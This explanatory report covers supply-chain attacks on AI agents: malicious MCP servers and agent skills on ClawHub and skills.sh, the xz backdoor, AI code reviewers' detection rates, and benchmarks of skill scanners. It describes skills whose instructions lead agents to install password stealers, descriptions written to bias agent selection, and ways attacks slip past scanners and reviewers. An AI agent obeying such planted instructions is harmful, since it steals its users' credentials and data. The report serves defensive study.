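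The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code. AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from executing. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says, more precisely, that the code ran when the extension started but its call to the command-line agent failed. Wiz's *CodeBreach* also says that the code ran on users' machines. Amazon could have prevented the attack by requiring a second person to approve every change to the main branch, including changes made by automated accounts.

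### The trusted maintainer of xz Utils

The attacker who compromised the compression tool xz Utils was one of the people responsible for review. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparation back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch. Over the following year, other accounts that were probably fake pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release.

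On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in binary files that looked like test data. Nobody was likely to read them closely, since a compression project needs many such files and they have no readable source code. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive, so reading the repository would not have revealed it. Comparing the two would have shown an extra file, but release archives often contain extra files for legitimate reasons.

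The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor because remote logins to some test machines had become slow. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. A memory-checking tool had also reported errors. Freund published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release, when the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. If it had not slowed logins noticeably, it might have gone undetected for much longer.

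Other people had seen the memory errors weeks earlier. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, then quietly changed the backdoor to remove the errors. A year before, Jia Tan had arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. When a maintainer is the attacker, users can't rely on that maintainer to investigate alarms, so somebody outside the project needs to see them too.

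| | postmark-mcp | Amazon Q | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who added the malicious code | The package's publisher | An outsider with a stolen token | A trusted maintainer |
| What led to its discovery | A scanner flagged a change in behaviour | AWS investigated a flaw in its build service | Logins were slow |
| Time from malicious release to public warning | 8 days | 6 days | 34 days |
| Known harm | Unknown number of copied emails | None | None |

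### What reading source code cannot prove

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into a form the computer can run. Thompson imagined a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it translates the system's login program. It also detects when it is translating a new version of itself, and inserts the code for both tricks into the result. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source. Every login program and new compiler built with this compiler will still be compromised, even though all the source code is clean.

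A reader of the source code can therefore vouch for a program only if they also trust the tools that built it. The TanStack and xz attackers used much simpler methods, but in both cases the build added malicious behaviour that a reader of the main source code would not have seen.

A second result limits what automated reviewers can do. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. The argument also works for malicious programs in general. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then does harm if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "malicious". Either verdict would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

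The proof doesn't rule out a detector that classifies nearly all real software correctly, or one that rejects whatever it cannot clear. It also has little to do with the difficulty in postmark-mcp, where a detector could have identified exactly what the program did without establishing whether the user wanted the copy.

### How often AI reviewers catch planted code

Companies increasingly use AI to review code, partly because they have so much code to review. Datadog, a monitoring company, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well AI reviewers find malicious changes.

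In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hide exploitable memory bugs in maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries. AI reviewers then had to find and repair the bugs. To score each review, the researchers reran the attacker's exploit on the resulting code. The table shows how often the exploit still worked.

| Where the attacker hid the bug | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
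|---|---|---|---|
| In one change, written from a task description | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| In one change, written with the genuine fix at hand | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| Among 50 to 199 genuine changes | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| All 1,088 attacks | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% |

Only 28 attacks got past all three reviewers. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so a second reviewer from another company would help considerably.

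The scoring understates how well GPT-6-Sol would block malicious changes. In most of its misses, it rejected the change but repaired the wrong code, and it left the code unchanged in only 21 cases. A project that discarded every change the model rejected would have kept out about 98% of the attacks. It might also have lost a lot of good work, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

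*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested smaller or older models as code reviewers on 208 attacks, mostly against Python web software. These attacks weakened protections such as login checks or payment rules, so they resemble the postmark-mcp line more than memory bugs do. When a single change contained the whole attack, the models caught 42 to 79%. When each attack was split into parts and mixed with 24 harmless changes, they caught 50 to 60% when examining the changes one at a time, but only 16 to 22% when examining the whole batch at once. An AI reviewer should therefore examine each update separately, before a backlog builds up.

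In one case, a reviewer accurately described two changes that weakened a login system but mistook them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. Someone reading the postmark-mcp code could likewise have noticed the blind copy and mistaken it for a legitimate design choice.

Datadog reports that its own AI reviewer detected every malicious change in its collection of known npm attacks. This is weaker evidence that the reviewer would detect new attacks, though it has also caught real attacks and penetration tests in daily use. There seems to be no comparable test of human reviewers from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

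Another approach is to run the changed code instead of reading it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that feeds automatically generated inputs to a new version of a program for ten minutes. Lily raises an alarm if the new version makes a combination of operating system requests that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not make on the same input. It detected 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false positive rates of 0.2% and 4.3%. It would probably have missed the postmark-mcp line, though, because adding a recipient to an email does not change the kinds of requests needed to send it.

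### Reviewing updates as well as new components

Two-person approval works best against an attacker who controls only one account or token. It could have stopped the direct commit to Amazon Q. It would have helped with xz Utils only if the second person had examined the test files and the release archive as well as the readable code. A user can't impose this rule on a stranger's project like postmark-mcp, but a company can require two of its own employees to approve each new version before its agents receive it.

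Those employees should compare the new package with the one they approved before, using the files the registry delivers. Reading the source on GitHub would not have exposed the malicious line in postmark-mcp, because ActiveCampaign's repository never contained it. In each comparison, they can check whether the new version sends data anywhere the old one did not.

Nobody can review every update to every dependency. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) points out that an application may have hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies, which leaves developers with "blind approvals" of most changes. It makes sense for people to review the few components that can send email, move money or read private data, and for an AI reviewer to check the rest. Many MCP servers are small enough for a person to read each update in minutes.

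A company can also record a hash of each MCP tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The agent's software checks the hash each time it connects and asks for new approval if it has changed. This would catch a swapped description like the one in the NSA's example, but it would not have caught the postmark-mcp update, which changed the code and left the description the same. If a server runs on the user's own computer, a lockfile with a hash of the whole package covers the code too. This isn't possible for a remote server, because the user never receives the code.

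## Screening agent skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It can run commands, change files and send web requests, and many owners connect it to their email, chat and calendar accounts. Most users get skills for it from ClawHub, a public registry that opened in January 2026. By the end of that month, attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills.

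A skill works with whatever access the agent already has. OpenClaw warns that a malicious skill could steal data, run commands, send messages in the user's name and download other programs. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once, says in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that the damage can extend to the whole machine unless the user has put the agent in a sandbox.

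### The first wave

At the start of February, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and ClawHub's own command-line program. Their instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

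VirusTotal looked at one of these skills and found that no antivirus engine had flagged it. The file contained almost no code, only instructions that led to the malware.

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. A simple daily limit on how many skills each new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably.

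Reports differ on the size of this first wave. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives 1,184 malicious skills, the same as Antiy's count. Antiy searched ClawHub's whole upload history up to 5 February, including packages since removed, whereas Koi's first audit covered only the skills on offer at the time. Koi raised its total to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's count came between Koi's two, so later growth can't explain why it is higher than Koi's second total. Antiy's figure is the better measure of how much the attackers uploaded, while Koi's first figure better reflects what a user browsing ClawHub might have installed.

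The number of malicious skills found also depends on how "malicious" is defined. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classified only 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious. Those 49 include a skill for manipulating votes with multiple accounts, which harms other people rather than the person who installs it. The audit covered fewer skills than Koi's, so its sample may predate the mass upload on 31 January.

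None of these counts measures victims. Antiy found that 60 malicious skills from one publisher were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection.

### VirusTotal and ClawScan

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. Reporting helps only after several people have noticed a problem, and victims of a password stealer may not notice one.

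Later in February, ClawHub began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports. VirusTotal checks whether the file is already in its database. If not, a language model analyses the whole skill, including its instructions, and summarises what the skill would do. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that cleverly worded instructions could still get through.

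ClawHub also built its own reviewer, ClawScan, to find risks that antivirus engines don't look for. For example, a skill that summarises a user's logs might also send them to a stranger without containing any known malware. ClawScan uses an AI agent to judge whether a skill does what its description claims. In June, OpenClaw announced that this agent now also received findings from NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, along with those from VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code patterns.

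OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. A warning that applies to 38% of the registry does little to help users choose a skill, and many people will probably learn to ignore it.

The scanners rarely agreed. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, although SkillSpector had flagged almost half of all skills. According to OpenClaw, this is because VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for anything that gives an agent risky powers. That is a good reason to use several scanners, but somebody then has to decide which findings matter.

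### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences. The team found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it did | Result of screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two trading assistants for Mac users | Led the user or agent to install a password stealer | One had passed, and the other had no verdict |
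| A tool for connecting online services | Delivered Atomic Stealer | VirusTotal had found it clean |
| A financial adviser | Recommended products through links that earned its publisher commission | Not blocked |
| A cryptocurrency tool | Pooled users' money to launch a token that its operator had bought first at the lowest price | Not blocked |

The trading assistants are the most worrying failure because they used the same false prerequisite as the January campaign. Koi had described that trick in detail more than three months before the attacker published them. The online services tool was built so that many scanners would not examine it fully. JFrog, another security company, publicly identified it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

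That tool also fetched its malware from a server that researchers had linked to the January campaign. Blocking publicly reported malicious addresses would therefore have protected a user even though the scan had failed. The trading assistants used a new server, so only a list of permitted addresses would have helped against them.

The financial adviser is harder to classify. Many honest websites earn commission on the products they recommend, and Unit 42 does not report that this skill stole anything. But it presented the links as expert advice, and it fetched its list of about 60 products from a web address that earlier attacks had used. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a user who checked the recommendations at installation could later get different ones.

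A skill that depends on an outside page can become dangerous without any change to the skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the security company AIR demonstrated this in June. AIR got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces, then replaced the content of a page that the skill told agents to consult. Rescanning the skill's files every day would not have revealed the switch, because they stayed the same.

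After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned their publishers. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its study shows that screening missed some malicious skills but does not show what share it missed.

### Copied skills on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker got malicious skills onto the trending list of skills.sh, another registry, run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copied skills were as harmless as the originals when they first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a credential stealer. The highest-ranked of the copied skills was eighth on the trending list that day.

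Zenity found the skills late on 1 August, 21 days after they turned malicious. Its researchers had run them with a live agent in a sandbox and watched the agent collect credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers discovered the first in under two hours and the second within one. The stealers were similar to those in the skills, so researchers probably found the packages sooner because people and automated systems watch PyPI more closely than ClawHub. A seven-day waiting period would have kept out both packages, but it would have ended two weeks before anyone raised the alarm about the skills.

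Malicious skills other than the Paperclip copies also became popular. In August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens in public registries. One had been installed more than 250,000 times over several months and had reached the top 150 on its registry.

### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies. Zenity stresses that this is a total across several skills and doesn't count unique users.

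The number of separate installations was probably much lower than 1.7 million. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual skills had similar totals of nearly 300,000 each. The most likely explanation is that most people installed all six together and skills.sh counted each installation about six times. That would mean roughly 300,000 installations, many of which could still be repeats by the same user or automated job.

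Installing one of these skills also did not necessarily infect the machine. The added instructions were in a setup guide, which an agent would normally open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. But a single infection on a build server can do serious damage, so the harm could be smaller or larger than the install count suggests. To estimate the number of victims, investigators would need records from the attacker's server or from the networks of people who installed the skills.

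Install counts are an even worse guide to safety. They show that people or programs fetched a skill, not that anyone read it. They also carry over between versions, so the Paperclip copies kept the installs they had gained while clean. A high place on the trending list then attracts more users, which raises the count further. Popularity can still help if it attracts researchers' attention, as it does on PyPI, but the Paperclip copies spent three weeks on the trending list without attracting it.

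### Descriptions written to win selection

An agent may also choose between skills itself, based on their names and descriptions. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested how easily a publisher could influence that choice. They took the top 20 ClawHub skills in each of five categories, such as email and travel, and made four copies of each. Each copy did the same job as the original, but its description had one extra sentence that exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, claimed that its publisher actively maintained it, or called it trustworthy.

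An agent then had to choose between an original and a copy for a realistic task. Each of four language models completed five tasks for each of the 400 copies, or 2,000 trials per model. The agents chose the copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with about 50% expected if the extra sentence had made no difference. All four models preferred the copies, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose them more than 80% of the time. Extra sentences that used exaggeration or urging were the most effective.

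The two skills in each trial were otherwise identical, so the agent had little else to base its choice on. The experiment does not show that an agent would choose a skill with a boastful description over a better one, or over twenty competitors. But an attacker who copies a popular skill creates almost the same situation, and the agent cannot check a claim of trustworthiness from the description alone.

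A skill must first appear in the search results, and Saha and colleagues found that added text could help there too. They used a scoring formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = match of words + match of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, a skill's first 100 downloads raise its score about as much as the next 10,000. This gives new skills a fair chance against established ones, but it also lets an attacker gain a large advantage with few fake downloads. When Saha and colleagues gave altered skills 579 downloads, an average number, the altered skills outranked the skills they were compared with in 74% of cases. Altered skills with no downloads outranked newly published ones in 94% of cases at launch, but in only 40% an hour later, when the genuine skills had gained some downloads.

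The researchers ran these tests on their own computers, so ClawHub's real search may behave differently. Still, a high search position seems to be weak evidence that a skill is relevant, and it is no evidence that the skill is safe. Registries could help by showing agents facts that a publisher cannot write, such as the account's age and the date of the last change.

### ClawHub's rules in late 2026

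Screening has made it much harder to repeat the January campaign, in which one account uploaded hundreds of nearly identical malicious skills. ClawHub now checks publishers for signs of abuse every day, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. A publisher who crosses the ban threshold can receive an automatic warning and lose the account if the problem continues past a deadline. ClawHub can also hide a publisher's existing skills and hold back new ones while staff investigate.

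In February, the VirusTotal scan ran after a skill was published. OpenClaw now says that new releases may stay unavailable until their review has finished. Holding a release until then prevents early users from installing a skill before anyone has checked it.

To counter the tricks described above, OpenClaw also forbids disguised installation commands and attempts to manipulate search results, download figures or other signs of trust. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) described ClawHub skills that were using official-looking names. A separate procedure addresses this problem by letting companies claim their own names, but it depends on the real owner noticing the impostor and submitting proof.

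By late November, each skill had an audit page with one of four main results: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a separate risk level describes how much power the skill has. This is better than a single "suspicious" label, since a useful email skill can be powerful without being deceptive. The audit combines ClawScan's judgement with findings from SkillSpector and A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent. An earlier version of *Security Audits* also listed VirusTotal, but the current one omits it without explanation. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner that flagged nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills in June.

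ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because A.I.G cannot inspect them. It would be sensible to extend this rule to everything the scanners cannot read in full. This would inconvenience some honest publishers, but it would have kept out the online services tool that Unit 42 found.

A Warn result comes with advice to use extra caution, so the user still decides whether to install the skill. In Saha and colleagues' imitation of ClawHub's earlier screening, about 32% of openly malicious skills received only a verdict of "suspicious" and would have remained available. A company can be stricter and block its staff from installing any skill that has not passed.

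OpenClaw acknowledges that a Pass does not guarantee that a skill is safe. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in November, AIR found a malicious copy of a popular coding skill on skills.sh that had passed three security audits. Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills instead of installing a stranger's. This is more practical for skills than for software packages, because a skill doesn't have to contain code, and a user can often write a page of instructions faster than they could vet someone else's.

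## Tests of scanners for malicious skills

ClawHub, skills.sh and other registries scan skills before people install them, so the value of a clean result depends on how often the scanners are wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured scanners' detection rates (the share of malicious skills they catch) and false positive rates (the share of harmless skills they flag). The same scanner often did well in one test and badly in another.

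### Harm that lies between text and code

Some malicious skills contain a harmful script, and others contain only harmful instructions, like the false prerequisites in the January campaign on ClawHub. The hardest to recognise are those whose instructions and script each look harmless alone. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which sounds sensible. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a web server, as many legitimate scripts do. A reviewer has to read both to realise that the skill sends the user's presentations to a third party.

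Harmless skills also read passwords, run commands and send data. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings. One skill for making telephone calls triggered a false alarm because it logs in by sending its access key to the service that issued the key.

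Combining older tools doesn't reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired scanners for software packages, which look for malicious code, with detectors for prompt injection, which look for hostile text. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5% of malicious skills. Neither kind of tool checks whether the code and instructions fit the task the skill advertises.

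### Tracing data from instructions into code

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, present a scanner of the same name that works in three stages:

1. It looks for sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. Fixed rules find them in code, and a language model finds those that the instructions only imply.
2. It builds a graph that links each operation to the files, commands and addresses involved, and traces data from one operation to the next. This can connect an instruction to collect diagnostics, a settings file that adds cloud credentials to the collection, and a script that uploads the result.
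3. It compares the graph with known attack patterns, and a language model judges whether the whole looks malicious.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the fixed rules for finding operations cut the detection rate from 92% to 27%, and removing the language model's final judgement raised the false positive rate from 5% to 49%. The rules supply most of the evidence, and the model is needed to recognise innocent explanations for it.

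Zhao and colleagues object that such judgements vary from one language model to another. Their scanner, SCS, uses the model mainly to translate each instruction into a line of a simplified programming language with a small set of operations, such as reading a file or sending data to a web address. SCS checks the translation for errors, such as operations that do not exist in the language, and joins it to the skill's scripts in one graph. It then labels each piece of data with how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. Fixed rules raise an alarm when, for example, sensitive data reaches an operation that sends it out. The model still decides whether a passage tells the agent to ignore its safety rules or only quotes such an instruction.

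Translation errors can still cause the rules to give wrong results. In a check of 400 instruction steps, the translation was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5%, depending on the model.

### Samples confirmed by running them

Testing a scanner well requires many skills that are definitely malicious, but the known real ones are few and similar. Guo and colleagues therefore generated more. They listed 108 combinations of where an attack sits in a skill, what it does and how the attacker inserts it. For each combination, a language model added a known attack technique to a copy of a popular legitimate skill. A coding agent then ran each modified skill in a sandbox, where monitoring software recorded file changes, new processes and network connections.

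The researchers kept a sample if these records matched the intended behaviour, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the behaviour had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The final test set also contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 27 from scanner developers' own tests, and 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as harmless examples.

The confirmation is weaker for text-only attacks because they leave no trace in the system records, and because Guo and colleagues also accepted a sample if the agent recognised the attack and refused to carry it out. Such a skill contains hostile instructions, but the run did not show that it would harm anyone.

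### How the scanners scored

Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from earlier collections, including MalSkillBench, and tested six scanners, most of them in use at public registries. The table compares their results with those of the other three tests. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. Ranges show results with different language models. For scanners that use a language model, the figures from Zhao and colleagues are averages over five models.

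| Scanner | Wang and colleagues, 200 skills | Guo and colleagues, 7,944 skills | Zhao and colleagues, 234 skills | Yang and colleagues, 1,477 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, with a language model | 96%, 23% | 93%, 37% | 90%, 53% | 88–95%, 17–18% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | Not tested | 87%, 16% | 84%, 18% | 80–88%, 7–14% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with a language model | Not tested | Not tested | 88%, 51% | 69–94%, 7–22% |
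| MalSkills | 92%, 5% | Not tested | 94%, 60% | Not tested |
| SCS | Not tested | Not tested | 95%, 24% | Not tested |
| Sentry's Skill Scanner, with a language model | Not tested | 98%, 23% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VirusTotal | Not tested | 22%, 0.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| skill-vetter, a skill that guides an agent through a review | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 92–95%, 6–31% |
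| ClawHub's rule-based engine | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 7%, 0% |

Detection rates are fairly consistent for most scanners that use a language model, but false positive rates are not. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in its developers' test and about 60% in a test by Zhao and colleagues, who were presenting a rival scanner. The two tests shared many malicious samples, so the difference must come mainly from the harmless samples and the language models. The rate ranged from 38% to 80% across the five models Zhao and colleagues used. Developers may also find better settings for their own tool than for a competitor's. Results from Yang and colleagues, who were not promoting a scanner of their own, therefore deserve more weight.

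The tools that raise few false alarms miss many malicious skills. ClawHub's rule-based engine, one of several checks that the registry uses, flagged none of the 591 harmless skills but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate collection that merges 13 public sources, shows the same trade-off in three ready-made scanners.

Yang and colleagues found that the scanners with language models had noticed 64% to 90% of the attacks they let through. For example, skill-vetter dismissed some instructions to run an outside program because the skill itself contained no code, but the January attacks on ClawHub worked through such instructions in skills without code.

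Some of skill-vetter's errors seem fixable. The researchers gave it better instructions and tested it on 300 new samples from MalSkillBench, half of them harmless. With GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9, and missed attacks fell from 11 to 6.

### Whether the samples resemble real attacks

Real malicious skills are much less varied than the generated ones. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 86% relied on a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%. VirusTotal caught 88% of these samples, compared with 22% of the whole test set. It did well on skills that delivered malware but caught only 9% of the 33 that stole credentials directly.

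Even the 88% probably overstates how well VirusTotal detects malicious skills, because many of the malicious samples came from publicly reported campaigns and antivirus companies had had time to add them to their databases. VirusTotal's low false positive rate is also doubtful, because the 4,000 harmless samples had already passed ClawHub's screening, which relied partly on VirusTotal.

The generated samples have the opposite weakness, because they cover attacks that criminals have rarely tried. A scanner's average score on them therefore does not predict how many future attacks it will catch. The samples still help find blind spots. For example, A.I.G caught 99% of attacks in code but only 75% of those in text, and attackers could easily put more of their attacks in text.

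Detection rates can also fall sharply on unfamiliar attacks. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter running on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model caught 93% of malicious skills. It caught only about 45 of 154 (29%) in SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before.

Experts sometimes disagree about which skills are malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills in two registries. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 and judged 95 to be malicious, 34 harmless, and 28 risky or unclear. Zhao and colleagues call their PowerPoint skill a real-world example, but it may have been a researcher's demonstration, because its upload address contains the name of SkillJect, a research tool for attacking skills.

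### False alarms in a large registry

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues found their 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. At that rate, a scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would raise about 33 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught. These detection and false-alarm rates are illustrative, and no scanner in the table achieved both in any test.

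A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would catch about 149 of the 157 malicious skills, but it would also flag about 4,911 of the 98,223 harmless ones. Only about 3% of its 5,060 alerts would be correct. On ClawHub in early February, where Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, a much larger share of the same scanner's alerts would be correct.

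| | Two registries, January 2026 | ClawHub, early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills | 157 | 341 |
| Correct alerts | 149 | 324 |
| False alerts | 4,911 | 126 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 3% | 72% |

For half the alerts to be right in the larger collection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%.

Automatic blocking would have been reasonable on ClawHub in February if honest publishers had a way to appeal. In the larger collection, it would remove nearly 5,000 harmless skills to stop 149 malicious ones. Having a person review all 5,060 alerts would take about 840 hours at ten minutes each, and reviewers who see 33 false alarms for each real attack may start to approve skills without looking closely.

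A large registry should therefore block skills automatically only on evidence that is rarely wrong, such as a match with known malware. It can hold other flagged skills for a second check and send any unresolved cases to human reviewers. A company whose staff request 50 skills would get only two or three false alarms at a 5% false positive rate, so it can block every flagged skill until someone has reviewed it.

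Scans of real registries produced fewer false alarms than the benchmark results would predict.

| Scan | Skills scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share of flagged skills confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching by Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 | 4% |
| MalSkills | 150,108 | 620 | 400 | 65% |
| SCS | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 25% |

MalSkills wrongly flagged about 0.15% of the skills in seven registries, compared with 5% in its own benchmark. One likely reason is that benchmarks often use popular skills as harmless examples. Popular skills probably do more than the average skill, which makes false alarms more likely.

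The SCS result also depended heavily on two publishers, who accounted for 552 of the 627 confirmed skills. One of them had published 354, the same number as the busiest account in the January campaign. Without those two publishers, only 75 of the remaining 1,921 alerts, about 4%, would have been correct. Once a registry has removed a large campaign, the same scanner's alerts become much less reliable.

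### Disagreement and repository context

Requiring several scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but scanners seldom agree. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, nearly a third.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
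| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A registry that acted only on unanimous verdicts could miss any attack that one of the five was not designed to detect.

Holzbauer and colleagues instead checked whether flagged skills made sense in the GitHub projects that contained them. They took a random sample of the 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged. For 2,887 sampled cases, they could download the project and have a language model compare the skill with the project's description and code. They combined this comparison with the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 of these cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

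This suggests that most of the alerts were false, but the share that were right is probably higher than 0.52%. A flagged skill could remain suspicious only if its project looked suspicious as a whole, so the check could miss one bad skill in an ordinary project. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one project in ten.

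An attacker can also supply the context, as happened with the malicious Paperclip skills on skills.sh. They came in a copy of the real Paperclip repository, so their description and code would probably have matched. The method can't check most ClawHub skills because they have no linked repository. It costs about one cent per skill, which makes it a cheap way to decide which alerts people should read first, but a registry should not use it to clear skills automatically.

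A scanner may also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with the same model and settings, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57% of the skills from Liu and colleagues' survey, and A.I.G changed its verdict on 64%. Overall accuracy varied much less, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A registry that rescans its skills should therefore keep a malicious verdict in force until a person has reviewed it, even if the next scan finds nothing malicious.

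### What a clean result is worth

In the example with 98,380 skills, the scanner would pass about 93,320, including eight malicious ones. A user who installed one of these at random would have about a one in 12,000 chance of getting a malicious skill, compared with one in 630 without scanning. That reduction is worthwhile for a check that takes a few minutes at most. Scanning is most reliable against known malware and copies of a known attack, which make up most of the malicious skills found so far. It is much less reliable against a new attack written in ordinary language.

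A clean result also applies only to the files the scanner examined. Skills.sh sends users to GitHub for a skill's files, so the files can change after the scan. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and another registry that a stranger could have replaced by registering the names of seven abandoned repositories, much as in the npm naming flaw. One had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent such replacements.

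Registries can close this gap by storing the scanned files and delivering exactly those, as ClawHub does. Users can check a hash of the files, as with a local MCP server. Neither measure covers outside content, such as the page that AIR replaced in its demonstration.

Running a skill in a sandbox before approval can reveal some behavior that a scanner can't detect from the files. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspicious skills several times, with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something that warranted a closer look. But each run lasted at most 60 seconds. A skill that acts only on a later date, or only when it finds a real customer database, would have appeared harmless.

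Sandbox runs don't eliminate false alarms either. The scanner in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) both reads and runs each skill, and it wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless skills. In one case, the risk score from the run was below the alarm threshold, but the scanner still flagged the skill as malicious, partly because its installation instructions downloaded and ran a script.

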